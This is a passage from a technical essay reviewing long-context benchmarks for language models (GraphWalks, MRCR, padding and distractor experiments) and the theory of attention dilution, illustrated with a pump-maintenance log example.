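At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 was almost perfect on the parents test. One of five runs had no errors, and the other four each missed one node, in the same problem. At a million tokens it lost only 2.5 points. On the BFS test it was nine points short of perfect at 256,000 tokens and lost another 12 by a million.

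A model that rarely fails at one lookup can often fail at a chain of them. If it gets each lookup right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it will get 20 in a row right about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). This calculation doesn't apply exactly to F1 scores, because F1 gives partial credit. The BFS decline also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a longer list describes a larger network.

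A good score at 256,000 tokens does not reliably predict the score at a million. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored within a point of each other at 256,000 tokens on both parents and BFS questions. At a million tokens, Opus 4.8 scored 12 points lower than Mythos Preview on parents and 6 points lower on BFS.

GPT-5.5's lower scores may partly reflect a difference in scoring, because its figures come from OpenAI and the correction for empty answers is part of Anthropic's own scoring. GPT-5.5's drop between the two lengths is safer to interpret, since OpenAI presumably scored both in the same way. It lost about 32 points on parents and 28 on BFS. Outsiders will struggle to check the Claude models' results on the million-token set, because its problems slightly exceed the limit of Anthropic's public interface.

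Google DeepMind compared newer models on BFS problems of 256,000 to a million tokens. Its own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 84.2. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.8, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0. If Carbon's score holds up elsewhere, at least one model is close to the maximum score on the hardest of these tests.

The Claude results in that comparison are puzzling because Fable 5.1's average of 65.0 is below what its predecessor scored at either end of the same range in Anthropic's test, and an average over the range should fall between the scores at its two ends. The newer model may have become worse at the task. It seems at least as likely that the two companies used different prompts, scored empty answers differently or let the models reason for different amounts of time. The scores can therefore be used to rank models within one company's table,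 but not to compare models across the two tables.

The same problem affects MRCR, of which Google and OpenAI each have a version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives results for four models on Google's version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two on OpenAI's. All the scores below are for eight needles, in percent:

| Model | Source | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
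| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | up to 128K, averaged | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Google DeepMind | up to 128K, averaged | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google DeepMind | up to 128K, averaged | 91.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Google DeepMind | up to 128K, averaged | 81.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 256K–512K | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 512K–1M | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 256K–512K | 91.5 |
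| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 512K–1M | 73.8 |

Scores have risen fast. In June 2025 the best model in Google's comparison averaged 58 percent on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and 14 months later a cheap, fast model averaged 97 percent. GPT-6 Astra then got every item right at up to half a million tokens. Astra's score fell by less than four points between the two settings, compared with almost 18 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

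Both sets of figures somewhat overstate the models' performance. Google's average includes conversations shorter than 128,000 tokens, so the score at the full 128,000 is probably lower. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepts a million tokens, but the table has no score at that length. OpenAI reports the best result from any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who runs the model at a cheaper setting may get worse results. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warned in March against comparing MRCR scores from different sources, partly for this reason.

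That review also described eight-needle MRCR as the core long-context test of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By June, the long-context section of Anthropic's card contained only GraphWalks. In September, the same section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contained only ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. ProgramBench doesn't compare short inputs with long ones, so it can't show whether reliability falls as inputs grow, though long coding work may be closer to what customers pay for. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes neither GraphWalks nor MRCR.

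### How much of the window is usable

Effective context length is the longest input, in tokens, at which a model's score still meets a threshold chosen by the tester. RULER used a fixed threshold of 85.6 percent, the score of a small Llama 2 model at 4,000 tokens. NoLiMa set each model's threshold at 85 percent of its own score on short texts. By that standard, GPT-4o had an effective length of 8,000 tokens, compared with its context window of 128,000.

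Applying Epoch AI's bar of 80 percent to the laboratories' scores gives these results:

| Model | Test | Longest reported setting at 80 percent or above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR | 512K–1M |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR | 256K–512K |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, parents | 1M |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, BFS | 256K |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, parents | 1M |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, BFS | 256K |
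| GPT-5.5 | GraphWalks, parents | 256K |
| GPT-5.5 | GraphWalks, BFS | none |

Mythos 5 scores 0.6 points below the threshold on BFS at a million tokens. If the threshold were 79 percent, the same model's effective length on that test would be about four times as long.

An 80 percent threshold is low for record-keeping. If the manager asks for 20 dates and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, four will be wrong on average, and nothing in the answer will show which ones. At 99 percent, one date will be wrong in every five such requests on average.

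Developers don't always use a model's whole context window. In a test of web research with a budget of ten million tokens, Anthropic had Mythos 5 replace its history with a summary whenever the history reached 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the window. The reason may be cost as well as accuracy. On another research benchmark, Anthropic let the Claude models work with up to 980,000 tokens and no summaries, because summarising did not help much there.

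The pump log is shorter than any input in the GraphWalks table. Its length should rarely cause a current frontier model to fail a single lookup. In 2024, by contrast, most models could fail at 32,000 tokens when the question didn't repeat the text's wording.

### What a perfect score proves

A perfect needle score shows that the model can find a fact anywhere in the input when the question names it. This rules out one explanation for errors, that the model cannot reach part of the text. A perfect MRCR score also shows that the model can tell the item apart from seven lookalikes and copy it accurately. If GPT-6 Astra gives the wrong date for pump 7's sixth trip, the length of the log is unlikely to be the whole reason.

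Both tests specify what the model should look for. Suppose ten of pump 7's trips came within an hour of a voltage dip, the crew recorded the dips in separate entries, and nobody has asked about voltage. To report this, the model has to notice that the entries are related and judge that the manager would want to know. No needle test measures whether a model can do this. A request such as "tell me if anything looks wrong" gives the model no name, wording or position to search for, so any entry could be relevant.

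Models do sometimes notice such things. Google DeepMind quotes a legal customer who says that Gemini 4 Argon found a relevant detail that the human expert's answer key had missed. But one success that a vendor chose to publish doesn't give a rate, which would require knowing how many such details the model missed. Counting those in a real archive would require somebody to read all of it, whereas the tester in a needle test planted the needle and already knows what a complete answer contains.

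The tests are even less informative about whether a model will decline to answer when the information is missing. The information is always present in the plain needle test, the RULER tasks above, the standard NoLiMa questions and MRCR. A model that always returns the closest match, however poor, can therefore get full marks. Such a model would give the manager a date for the generator test that never happened. Roig's results for Llama 3.1 70B showed how much a model's ability to find information can differ from its ability to decline when there is none to find.

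A better model does not necessarily decline to answer more often, either. On factual questions without a supporting document, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. In a separate audit of its behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs. The first result concerns memory rather than reading, and neither shows what the model would do with the generator question. Together, the results suggest that a tester has to measure directly how often a model declines.

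The needle test needs only a small change to do this. The tester runs each trial once with the needle and once without, asking the same question both times. Let h be the share of trials with a needle in which the model finds it, and f the share of trials without one in which the model gives an answer anyway. A model that always answers can score an h of 1, but its f will also be 1. *Michelangelo* includes a similar task, in which "I don't know" is often the right answer, but the laboratories' tables above report MRCR and omit that task.

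## Experiments that change only the length of the input

A wrong answer in a long needle test can mean that the model never found the needle, or that it confused the needle with something similar. Neither failure shows that length alone lowers accuracy. To test that, an experimenter has to lengthen the input while keeping the evidence easy to find and adding nothing that could be confused with it. If length alone does lower accuracy, the manager should give the model page 143 instead of the whole pump log, even if the model could have found that page by itself.

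### Padding between the evidence and the question

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question. The problems came from GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). In a fourth task, VarSum, the model is given the values of 50 variables and must add three of them. Each input began with the evidence, continued with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays, and ended with the question.

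In separate runs, the researchers told the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays inserted, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same number as with no essays, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2 to 39.0 percent.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They then went further and masked the padding, which means that they barred the model's attention from it. The model could then use only the evidence and the question, but the positions it assigned to them were still 30,000 tokens apart. A last version put blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question were side by side. These are the losses at 30,000 tokens of padding, in percentage points:

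| Model and task | Score without padding (%) | Essays | Blank space | Masked padding | Blank space before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
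| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

(Unpadded scores varied a little between experiments. The second column gives those from the essay experiment.)

Du and colleagues summarise the losses as 13.9 to 85 percent. These figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out Llama's result on GSM8K, where adding essays never lowered the model's score by more than 12.3 points.

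The content of the padding mattered. With 7,500 tokens of padding, Llama's score on VarSum fell by 59 points when the padding was essays but only 8 when it was blank space. The distance between the evidence and the question also mattered, at least on some tasks. Moving the evidence next to the question cut Llama's loss on VarSum by more than half but made almost no difference on MMLU, and some loss remained in every version.

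In one example of such a failure, the model is given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and has to find x3. It answers 146 when there is no padding. With 25,000 blank tokens in between, it calculates that x2 is 100, but three steps later writes that it does not have the value of x2.

### How far to trust the drops

The copying test is weaker evidence of perfect retrieval than it seems, because it used a different prompt from the accuracy test. In the copying runs, the model wrote out the evidence in full. In the accuracy test, the model had to answer MMLU questions with only the number of the correct option, so it had to use a passage 30,000 tokens back without writing any of it down. A model that can copy a passage on request may still fail to use it when choosing an option.

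The models didn't always copy the text perfectly, either. At 30,000 tokens, Mistral's rate of exact copies on MMLU fell by 28.9 points, and Llama's on VarSum fell by 17. Mistral's context window is only 32,000 tokens, so the padding nearly filled it. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and Mistral's unpadded score on GSM8K ranged from 64.2 to 70.6 percent between experiments. A single loss of seven or eight points on that task is therefore weak evidence.

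The larger commercial models of the time did much better. Their scores without padding and with 30,000 blank tokens between evidence and question were as follows, in percent:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 100.0 → 100.0 | 90.2 → 85.4 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 → 80.8 | 95.3 → 89.3 | 83.2 → 89.4 |
| MMLU | 82.4 → 81.4 | 82.2 → 14.6 | 81.9 → 78.0 |
| HumanEval | 68.3 → 65.2 | 90.2 → 85.4 | 86.0 → 84.2 |

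Claude's score of 14.6 percent on MMLU can't be an ordinary loss of accuracy, because guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent. Many of the responses probably contained no valid option number, because Claude refused, commented on the blank space, or explained itself instead of giving only a number as instructed. Failed calls to the model may also have lowered the score. When Ghaffari and colleagues tested long inputs, GPT-4.1 completed every call, but the share of Claude's calls that failed rose from about 12 percent at 9,000 tokens to 60 percent at 35,000. Scoring failed calls as wrong answers would make accuracy appear to fall steeply with length even if the model read long inputs as well as short ones.

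Claude's rows for VarSum and HumanEval are also identical at every length, which is almost certainly a copying error. The VarSum row is probably the wrong one. Both rows include a score of 90.2 percent, which matches 148 correct answers on HumanEval's 164 problems. All the other VarSum scores are whole numbers, which suggests a set of 100 problems, and a score of 90.2 percent would be impossible on such a set. The model is called Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the paper's text but Claude 3.5 in the table.

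Except for Claude on MMLU, no commercial model lost more than seven points at 30,000 tokens, and Gemini gained six on GSM8K. The very large drops came from two open models with seven or eight billion parameters, both now old. Du and colleagues did not run the copying test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so even the small losses in those models might come from failing to retrieve the information.

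### Blank and masked padding are not neutral

Masking padding prevents it from distracting a model, because the model can't attend to masked text. Yet masked padding lowered Llama's scores more than visible essays did on both GSM8K and HumanEval. If masking did nothing except remove distraction, the masked padding should have lowered the scores less than the essays did.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared masked and visible padding. The model had to report the code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by padding made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99 percent of the time when the padding was visible, but only 48 to 54 percent of the time when the same padding was masked. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that masking leaves in the positions, which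 a model never encounters in training. Users' documents contain no such gap, so the drop is weak evidence about how models handle long documents.

Blank space was also a bad control, at least for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MMLU, the model scored 59.1 percent with no padding, 57.5 percent with neutral text that brought the input to 4,096 tokens, 53.9 percent with that text masked, and 36.0 percent with blank space. Du and colleagues had chosen blank space because they expected it to distract the model least.

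Liu repeated the masking test on MMLU with two other models and confirmed the earlier measurements, finding losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. The cause is still in doubt. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so length could still lower MMLU scores substantially at 30,000.

The claim about competition in the second half of Liu's title needs more caution. When Liu replaced the neutral text with sentences in the same form as the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the harm came from contradictions, sentences that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the input marks 4821 as the correct code, so a model that returns another of the river's stated codes has not misread anything. True distractors, sentences about the codes of other things, left accuracy at 97 percent or above in inputs of up to 2,048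 tokens. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether true distractors do more harm in longer inputs.

### Newer models reason less after irrelevant text

Copying a four-digit code takes no reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested harder tasks on newer models by putting a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays in front of a problem. The problem came last and was complete, so the model had nothing to retrieve. They used 400 olympiad maths problems and a set of graduate-level science questions (accuracy in percent):

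| Model | Maths, alone | Maths, after the plays | Science, alone | Science, after the plays | Change in reasoning length, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 82.1 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 57.6 | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 | −21% |

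The losses range from zero to almost 21 points. Gemini solved ten fewer maths problems with longer input. In repeated runs on 30 of the maths problems, Gemma and gpt-oss lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones.

All five models wrote less reasoning after the plays, and they mostly cut checking. Rodionov and colleagues examined the reasoning of an older model, Qwen3-32B, on an easier set of maths problems. With the plays, its reasoning was 12 percent shorter up to the first candidate answer and 36 percent shorter after it. In the traces they read, the model dismissed the plays as irrelevant in a line or two and understood the problem correctly.

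A further test shows that the extra text causes the early stopping. The researchers took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 with different amounts of Shakespeare in front. Although the reasoning up to that point was identical, the model ended it in 21 percent of cases with no added text, 26 percent with 128 tokens and 46 percent with 16,000. The model also became more confident, giving the same reasoning its highest confidence rating 62 percent of the time with no added text and 90 percent with 16,000 tokens.

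This is better evidence than the masking test that length does harm, because the padding is ordinary text and the models are much stronger. But it comes from maths and science problems rather than questions about documents. If the same thing happens when a model counts the trips of pump 7, the model will be less likely to recheck its count, and more certain of the result, when given the full log than when given an extract.

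Some of the harm may come from the mere presence of irrelevant text. Just a few hundred tokens of it shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 percent on the easier problems. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text of 1 to 300 tokens lowered the model's score for the right answer, but the effect stopped growing at about 50 tokens. Neither the padding tests nor the Shakespeare tests cover models as strong as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

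### What the added text contains

In 2025, Hong and colleagues at Chroma tested 18 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4. They kept the tasks simple and varied the filler. In every experiment, accuracy fell as the input grew longer.

The first experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. It used eight needles for each question and scored the resemblance with embedding models, which convert texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In short inputs, the better models tested found even the needles that least resembled the question. As the input grew, accuracy on those needles fell faster than on the others. The needle's position made no notable difference across the 11 places tested.

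Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to length, because the needle and the question stayed the same. But they wrote the needles to fit a common theme of the filler, which for Graham's essays was writing advice. A longer input therefore contained more writing advice, which counts as more distractors by their own definition. When they hid sentences about search software in the essays instead, the models did significantly better, and the best were nearly as accurate in long inputs as in short ones. The reverse swap, hiding writing advice among research papers, made little difference, so the topic of the filler is only part of the explanation.

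Another experiment shuffled the filler's sentences without changing its length. On average, the 18 models did better with the shuffled text, although one might expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Hong and colleagues have no explanation for this, but it shows that two inputs of the same length, made of the same sentences, can differ in difficulty.

They also had models copy out a series of 25 to 10,000 words, all the same except one, such as "apple" repeated with a single "apples". Every model got worse as the series grew. When it reached around 500 to 750 words, Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the input, and at 5,000 words Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. The output in this task grows with the input, so the results may reflect the difficulty of writing at length more than the difficulty of reading.

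The most realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Each model answered them once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version. The test doesn't isolate length, because the full history also contains distractors. This is also the result that best suits Chroma's commercial interest. The short versions contain only what a perfect search would find, and no product can search perfectly every time.

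Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often failed by declining to answer. Asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. In the needle tests with distractors, GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer. An accuracy score treats the two failures alike, but a manager told that the log has no date for the seal replacement will probably check, while one given a wrong date has no reason to. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four flagship models doing long web searches also gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their context windows were full.

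Measuring distraction separately requires holding the length constant and changing the content, which Ghaffari and colleagues did with several kinds of distractor. The only difference clearly larger than chance was in Claude's accuracy, which was 11 points lower with distractors in the same format as the evidence than with unrelated filler. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, even when it then took the wrong answer from that record.

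### The right document and the wrong year

Business archives are full of near-identical documents. Ben Faircloth of the company Seekr tested what this does to a model's answers, in a study that Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reported in November. He put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B (accuracy in percent):

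| What the model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1 | 30.4 |

In the second condition, the correct statement was always present, but the models sometimes appeared to answer from another year's statement. Faircloth identified these errors by tracing which document had influenced each answer, because the source of a wrong figure can't be determined from the figure alone.

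Out of 80 questions, Llama got only eight more wrong and Qwen four more. The added statements also made the input longer, and no reported condition added the same amount of unrelated text, so the study can't separate the effect of distraction from that of length. Most of the much larger drop in the third row came from the search picking the wrong statement. (Those scores count only the questions that the models answered.) For an archive like this one, improving the search would therefore prevent more errors than improving the model that reads the statements.

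### Copying the evidence out first

Du and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the model first copies the relevant passages out of the long input. The user or a program then puts those passages and the question into a new, short prompt, and the model answers from that prompt alone.

On GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, the method raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. It also raised accuracy without any padding, from 70.6 to 76.2 percent, so part of the gain is unrelated to length. On two question-answering tasks from RULER, GPT-4o gained at most four points, from 68.4 to 72.4 percent at 32,000 tokens, and it gained nothing on the easier task at 128,000 tokens.

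With this method, the model both writes the evidence down and gets a shorter input. Du and colleagues don't report how accurate the models were when they copied the evidence but answered with the padding still in place, which would separate the two effects. In a related test, Rodionov and colleagues took solutions that models had written after the Shakespeare text, added an instruction to check everything again, and either kept or removed the plays. Gemma 4 31B then scored 68.3 percent with the plays and 71.8 percent without them, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.5 and 69.3 percent. Removing the text appears to help, though the difference for Qwen is only three problems.

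Copying parts of a long input into its reasoning may not help a model at all. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) looked at maths problems with 64,000 tokens of context and found that the more of the input a model copied, the less accurate it was. This held for all seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Two Qwen models scored zero where copying was heaviest, mostly because they ran out of room before answering. The result is a correlation, and models may copy more when a problem is hard.

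The method depends on the model copying all the relevant evidence in the first step. Du and colleagues' padded problems had all the evidence in one labelled block at the top, which made it easy to copy. They left the small open models out of the RULER test because those models failed to find the evidence, which made the method worse than asking directly. If a model copies only 19 of pump 7's 23 trips into the new prompt, it can't recover the other four when it answers from that prompt. For a single fact such as the seal replacement, the copied entry at least gives the manager a pump number and a date to check against the log.

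## Theory and measurements inside the model

The padding experiments measured how much accuracy falls as an input grows, but not what goes wrong inside the model. The usual explanation is attention dilution, in which the relevant tokens receive a smaller share of attention as the input gets longer. The arithmetic is simple, and researchers have measured the effect in small open models, but it is less clear how much of the decline in accuracy it explains.

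### The attention formula

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which score and weigh tokens separately. For the token that the model is currently processing, a head computes a score for each of the n tokens it can see. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)),

where s_j is the score of token j and w_j is its weight. No weight is ever exactly zero. A lead of one point in score gives a token 2.7 times the weight, and a lead of ten points gives it about 22,000 times.

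Suppose that a single token on page 143 of the pump log holds the date of the seal replacement. Its score exceeds the scores of the other n − 1 tokens by D, and those are all equal. Its weight is then

w = e^D / (e^D + n − 1).

| Tokens in the input | Weight of the relevant token if D = 10 | D needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
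| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

The last column comes from setting e^D equal to n − 1, which gives D = ln(n − 1). If the lead stays fixed, the date's weight shrinks towards zero as the log grows. But raising the lead by 2.3 points offsets a tenfold increase in length, so a model that learns a slightly larger lead can handle a much longer input.

The other scores don't have to be equal for this to happen. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if all the scores stay within a range of width δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ / n. They also proved that such a range exists in every layer of a transformer with a finite vocabulary. In a small demonstration, they trained a model to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. Its attention concentrated on the right item in sets of that size, but spread out as they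 repeatedly doubled the set.

The theorem implies that dilution must eventually happen, at a length that depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two of Google's Gemma models as they read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average head had a spread of 5.7 points in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. Such a head can put at most about 7 percent of its weight on one token at that length, so D = 10 is generous for an average head. However, the widest spread in the larger model was 32.7, and the limit does not constrain that head until the input passes 100 trillion tokens. A model needs only a few sharp heads to find a date. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval at up to a million tokens shows that dilution does not restrict simple lookups to short inputs.

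### Lookalikes take more weight than length does

Real tokens don't all score equally, and those that score close to the right one take much more weight from it than unrelated tokens do. If ten other seal replacements each score one point below the right one, and each entry counts as a single token, together they take as much weight from it as about 81,000 unrelated tokens that score ten points below it. For the seal question, the number of similar repairs in the log could therefore matter far more than the number of pages.

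Theorists have reached much the same conclusion by studying how fast attention must sharpen as the input grows. Models usually sharpen it by multiplying every attention score by a factor that increases with the input length n, which widens the gaps between scores. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds that in a simplified model this factor should grow as log n. If it grows more slowly, the tokens' internal representations all become alike, and if it grows faster, each token ends up attending only to itself. The result supports the scaling already used in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. Other analyses had found that the factor should grow as the square root of log n or as (log n)². *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) traces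 the disagreement to how many tokens each analysis assumes have scores near the highest one. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that the required sharpness depends on the tokens that most closely match the attention head's query, rather than on the context as a whole.

Ghaffari and colleagues distinguish between a distractor that outscores the evidence and many lower-scoring tokens that together outweigh it. Sharpening attention helps with the lower-scoring tokens, but it makes an attention head put even more weight on a distractor that already outscores the evidence.

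Liu tested whether attention on the evidence predicts failure when a model must report a river's secret code. In each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence without filler, then recorded their attention in 126,473 trials. The evidence received 51 to 77 percent of their attention without filler, depending on the model, and 17 to 31 percent among competing statements. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the damage was negligible until the share fell to about 35 percent, and then rose steeply.

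Attention explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the input's length explained 2 to 8 percent. Much of this apparently strong support for dilution comes from the inputs that gave contradictory codes. In inputs without a contradiction, where losses were small, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent. The result is also a correlation, because Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed.

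### A retriever that loses documents

The fullest account of dilution in a working model comes from Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model, BlockSearch, solely to read a collection of short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, and return the code of the document that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens.

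The design avoids two problems found in other studies. Each document's tokens attend only to that document, so adding documents can't change how the model represents the relevant one. Position numbering also restarts with each document, so a larger collection doesn't move the relevant document further from the query.

The table gives the share of 400 web-search queries for which each system named the right document first. The last column compares the size of the relevant document's contribution to the attention output with the size of the whole output, in the BlockSearch layer where the model determines the first digit of its answer.

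| Documents | BlockSearch (%) | Embedding search (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Relevant document's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 35.0 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 0.01 |

The relevant document's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01, but the output as a whole shrank by only about 36 percent because content from the wrong documents replaced the relevant content. With 10,000 documents, the model gave 78 different codes in response to 100 queries, so it was not falling back on one default answer.

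Some heads still found the right document after the model had stopped naming it. With 5,000 documents, at least one of that layer's 16 heads ranked the right document first for 33 percent of queries, while the model named it for 18.8 percent. With 10,000 documents the figures were 8 percent and 0.2 percent. This comparison flatters the heads, because it counts a success if any one of the 16 is right, and the model has no obvious way to tell which one to trust. When Gollapudi and colleagues added up the heads' scores at 5,000 documents, the right document came first for only 6 percent of queries. (One row of their main results table puts the success of individual heads near 100 percent at every size, which contradicts their own analysis and is presumably a mistake.)

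### How much of the collapse is dilution

In the attention heads that retrieve the relevant document, that document's share of attention fell from 82 percent to 0.18 percent as the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents. Its odds fell by a factor of about 2,800. With D held fixed, the formula gives a drop by a factor of only 20, because the collection became 20 times as large. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the relevant document's score fell relative to the others.

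Most of that fall must come from a change in the model's representation of the query, because the document's own tokens never attend to the rest of the collection. Earlier layers had probably mixed the wrong documents into the query's representation, so later heads searched for the wrong content. If so, dilution compounds from layer to layer, and a calculation for one layer understates it.

The larger collections are also much harder to search by any method, because they contain more close lookalikes for each query. Embedding search compares the query with one document at a time, so a larger collection cannot dilute its attention, yet its success rate fell too, from 95.5 to 20.2 percent. The full collection contains 24 close lookalikes for each query. To make the smaller collections, Gollapudi and colleagues kept the 400 relevant documents and added others at random, so a collection of 500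 documents has on average one lookalike for every four queries.

Gemini 3 Flash stayed within about four points of the embedding search at every size, so lookalikes could explain nearly all of its decline, though Gollapudi and colleagues present that decline as evidence that the collapse is not specific to their model. The clearest evidence for dilution comes from HotpotQA, where BlockSearch fell from 97.0 to 0.5 percent while the embedding search fell only from 99.0 to 79.5. But BlockSearch was searching about 40 times as many documents as it had seen in training, and MSA-4B, a larger retriever trained on much longer inputs, still found 75.5 percent.

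### Changing how attention works

Gollapudi and colleagues then tried three changes to BlockSearch's attention. These are the success rates with the largest collections, in percent:

| Version | Web search | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Constant added to the denominator | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Length-scaled softmax | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Shortlist of 256 documents | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
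| Length-scaled softmax and shortlist | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Embedding search, for comparison | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

(The paper's text gives 20.0 percent for the combination on web search.)

The constant lets a head produce a weak output when nothing scores highly. It barely helped because it does not raise the relevant document's score relative to the others.

Length-scaled softmax multiplies every score by s·ln N, where N is the number of documents and s is a number learned in training. If the relevant document leads a typical competitor by Δ before scaling, its weight becomes roughly

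w = 1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ)).

This no longer shrinks as N grows, if sΔ is greater than one. The scaling makes D grow logarithmically, as required in the first table. In practice, the relevant document still received only 1.9 percent of the attention at 10,000 documents, but that was about eleven times as much as before and evidently enough to be useful.

The shortlist is a form of sparse attention, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation. BlockSearch scores the documents just past the midpoint of its 28 layers, and the later layers attend only to the best 256. The right document was on the shortlist for 96 percent of web-search queries, so most of the remaining errors are wrong choices among 256 documents, the number the model was trained on. On the lookalikes, BlockSearch named the right document only 20 percent of the time, but the embedding search did no better.

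Another test used queries that ask for a person who likes a particular thing, such as Joshua trees. The combined version found one of the two right biographies among 10,000 for 13.5 percent of queries, compared with 2.9 percent for the embedding search.

A more radical change is to replace softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. The simplest such function is sparsemax:

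w_j = max(0, s_j − τ),

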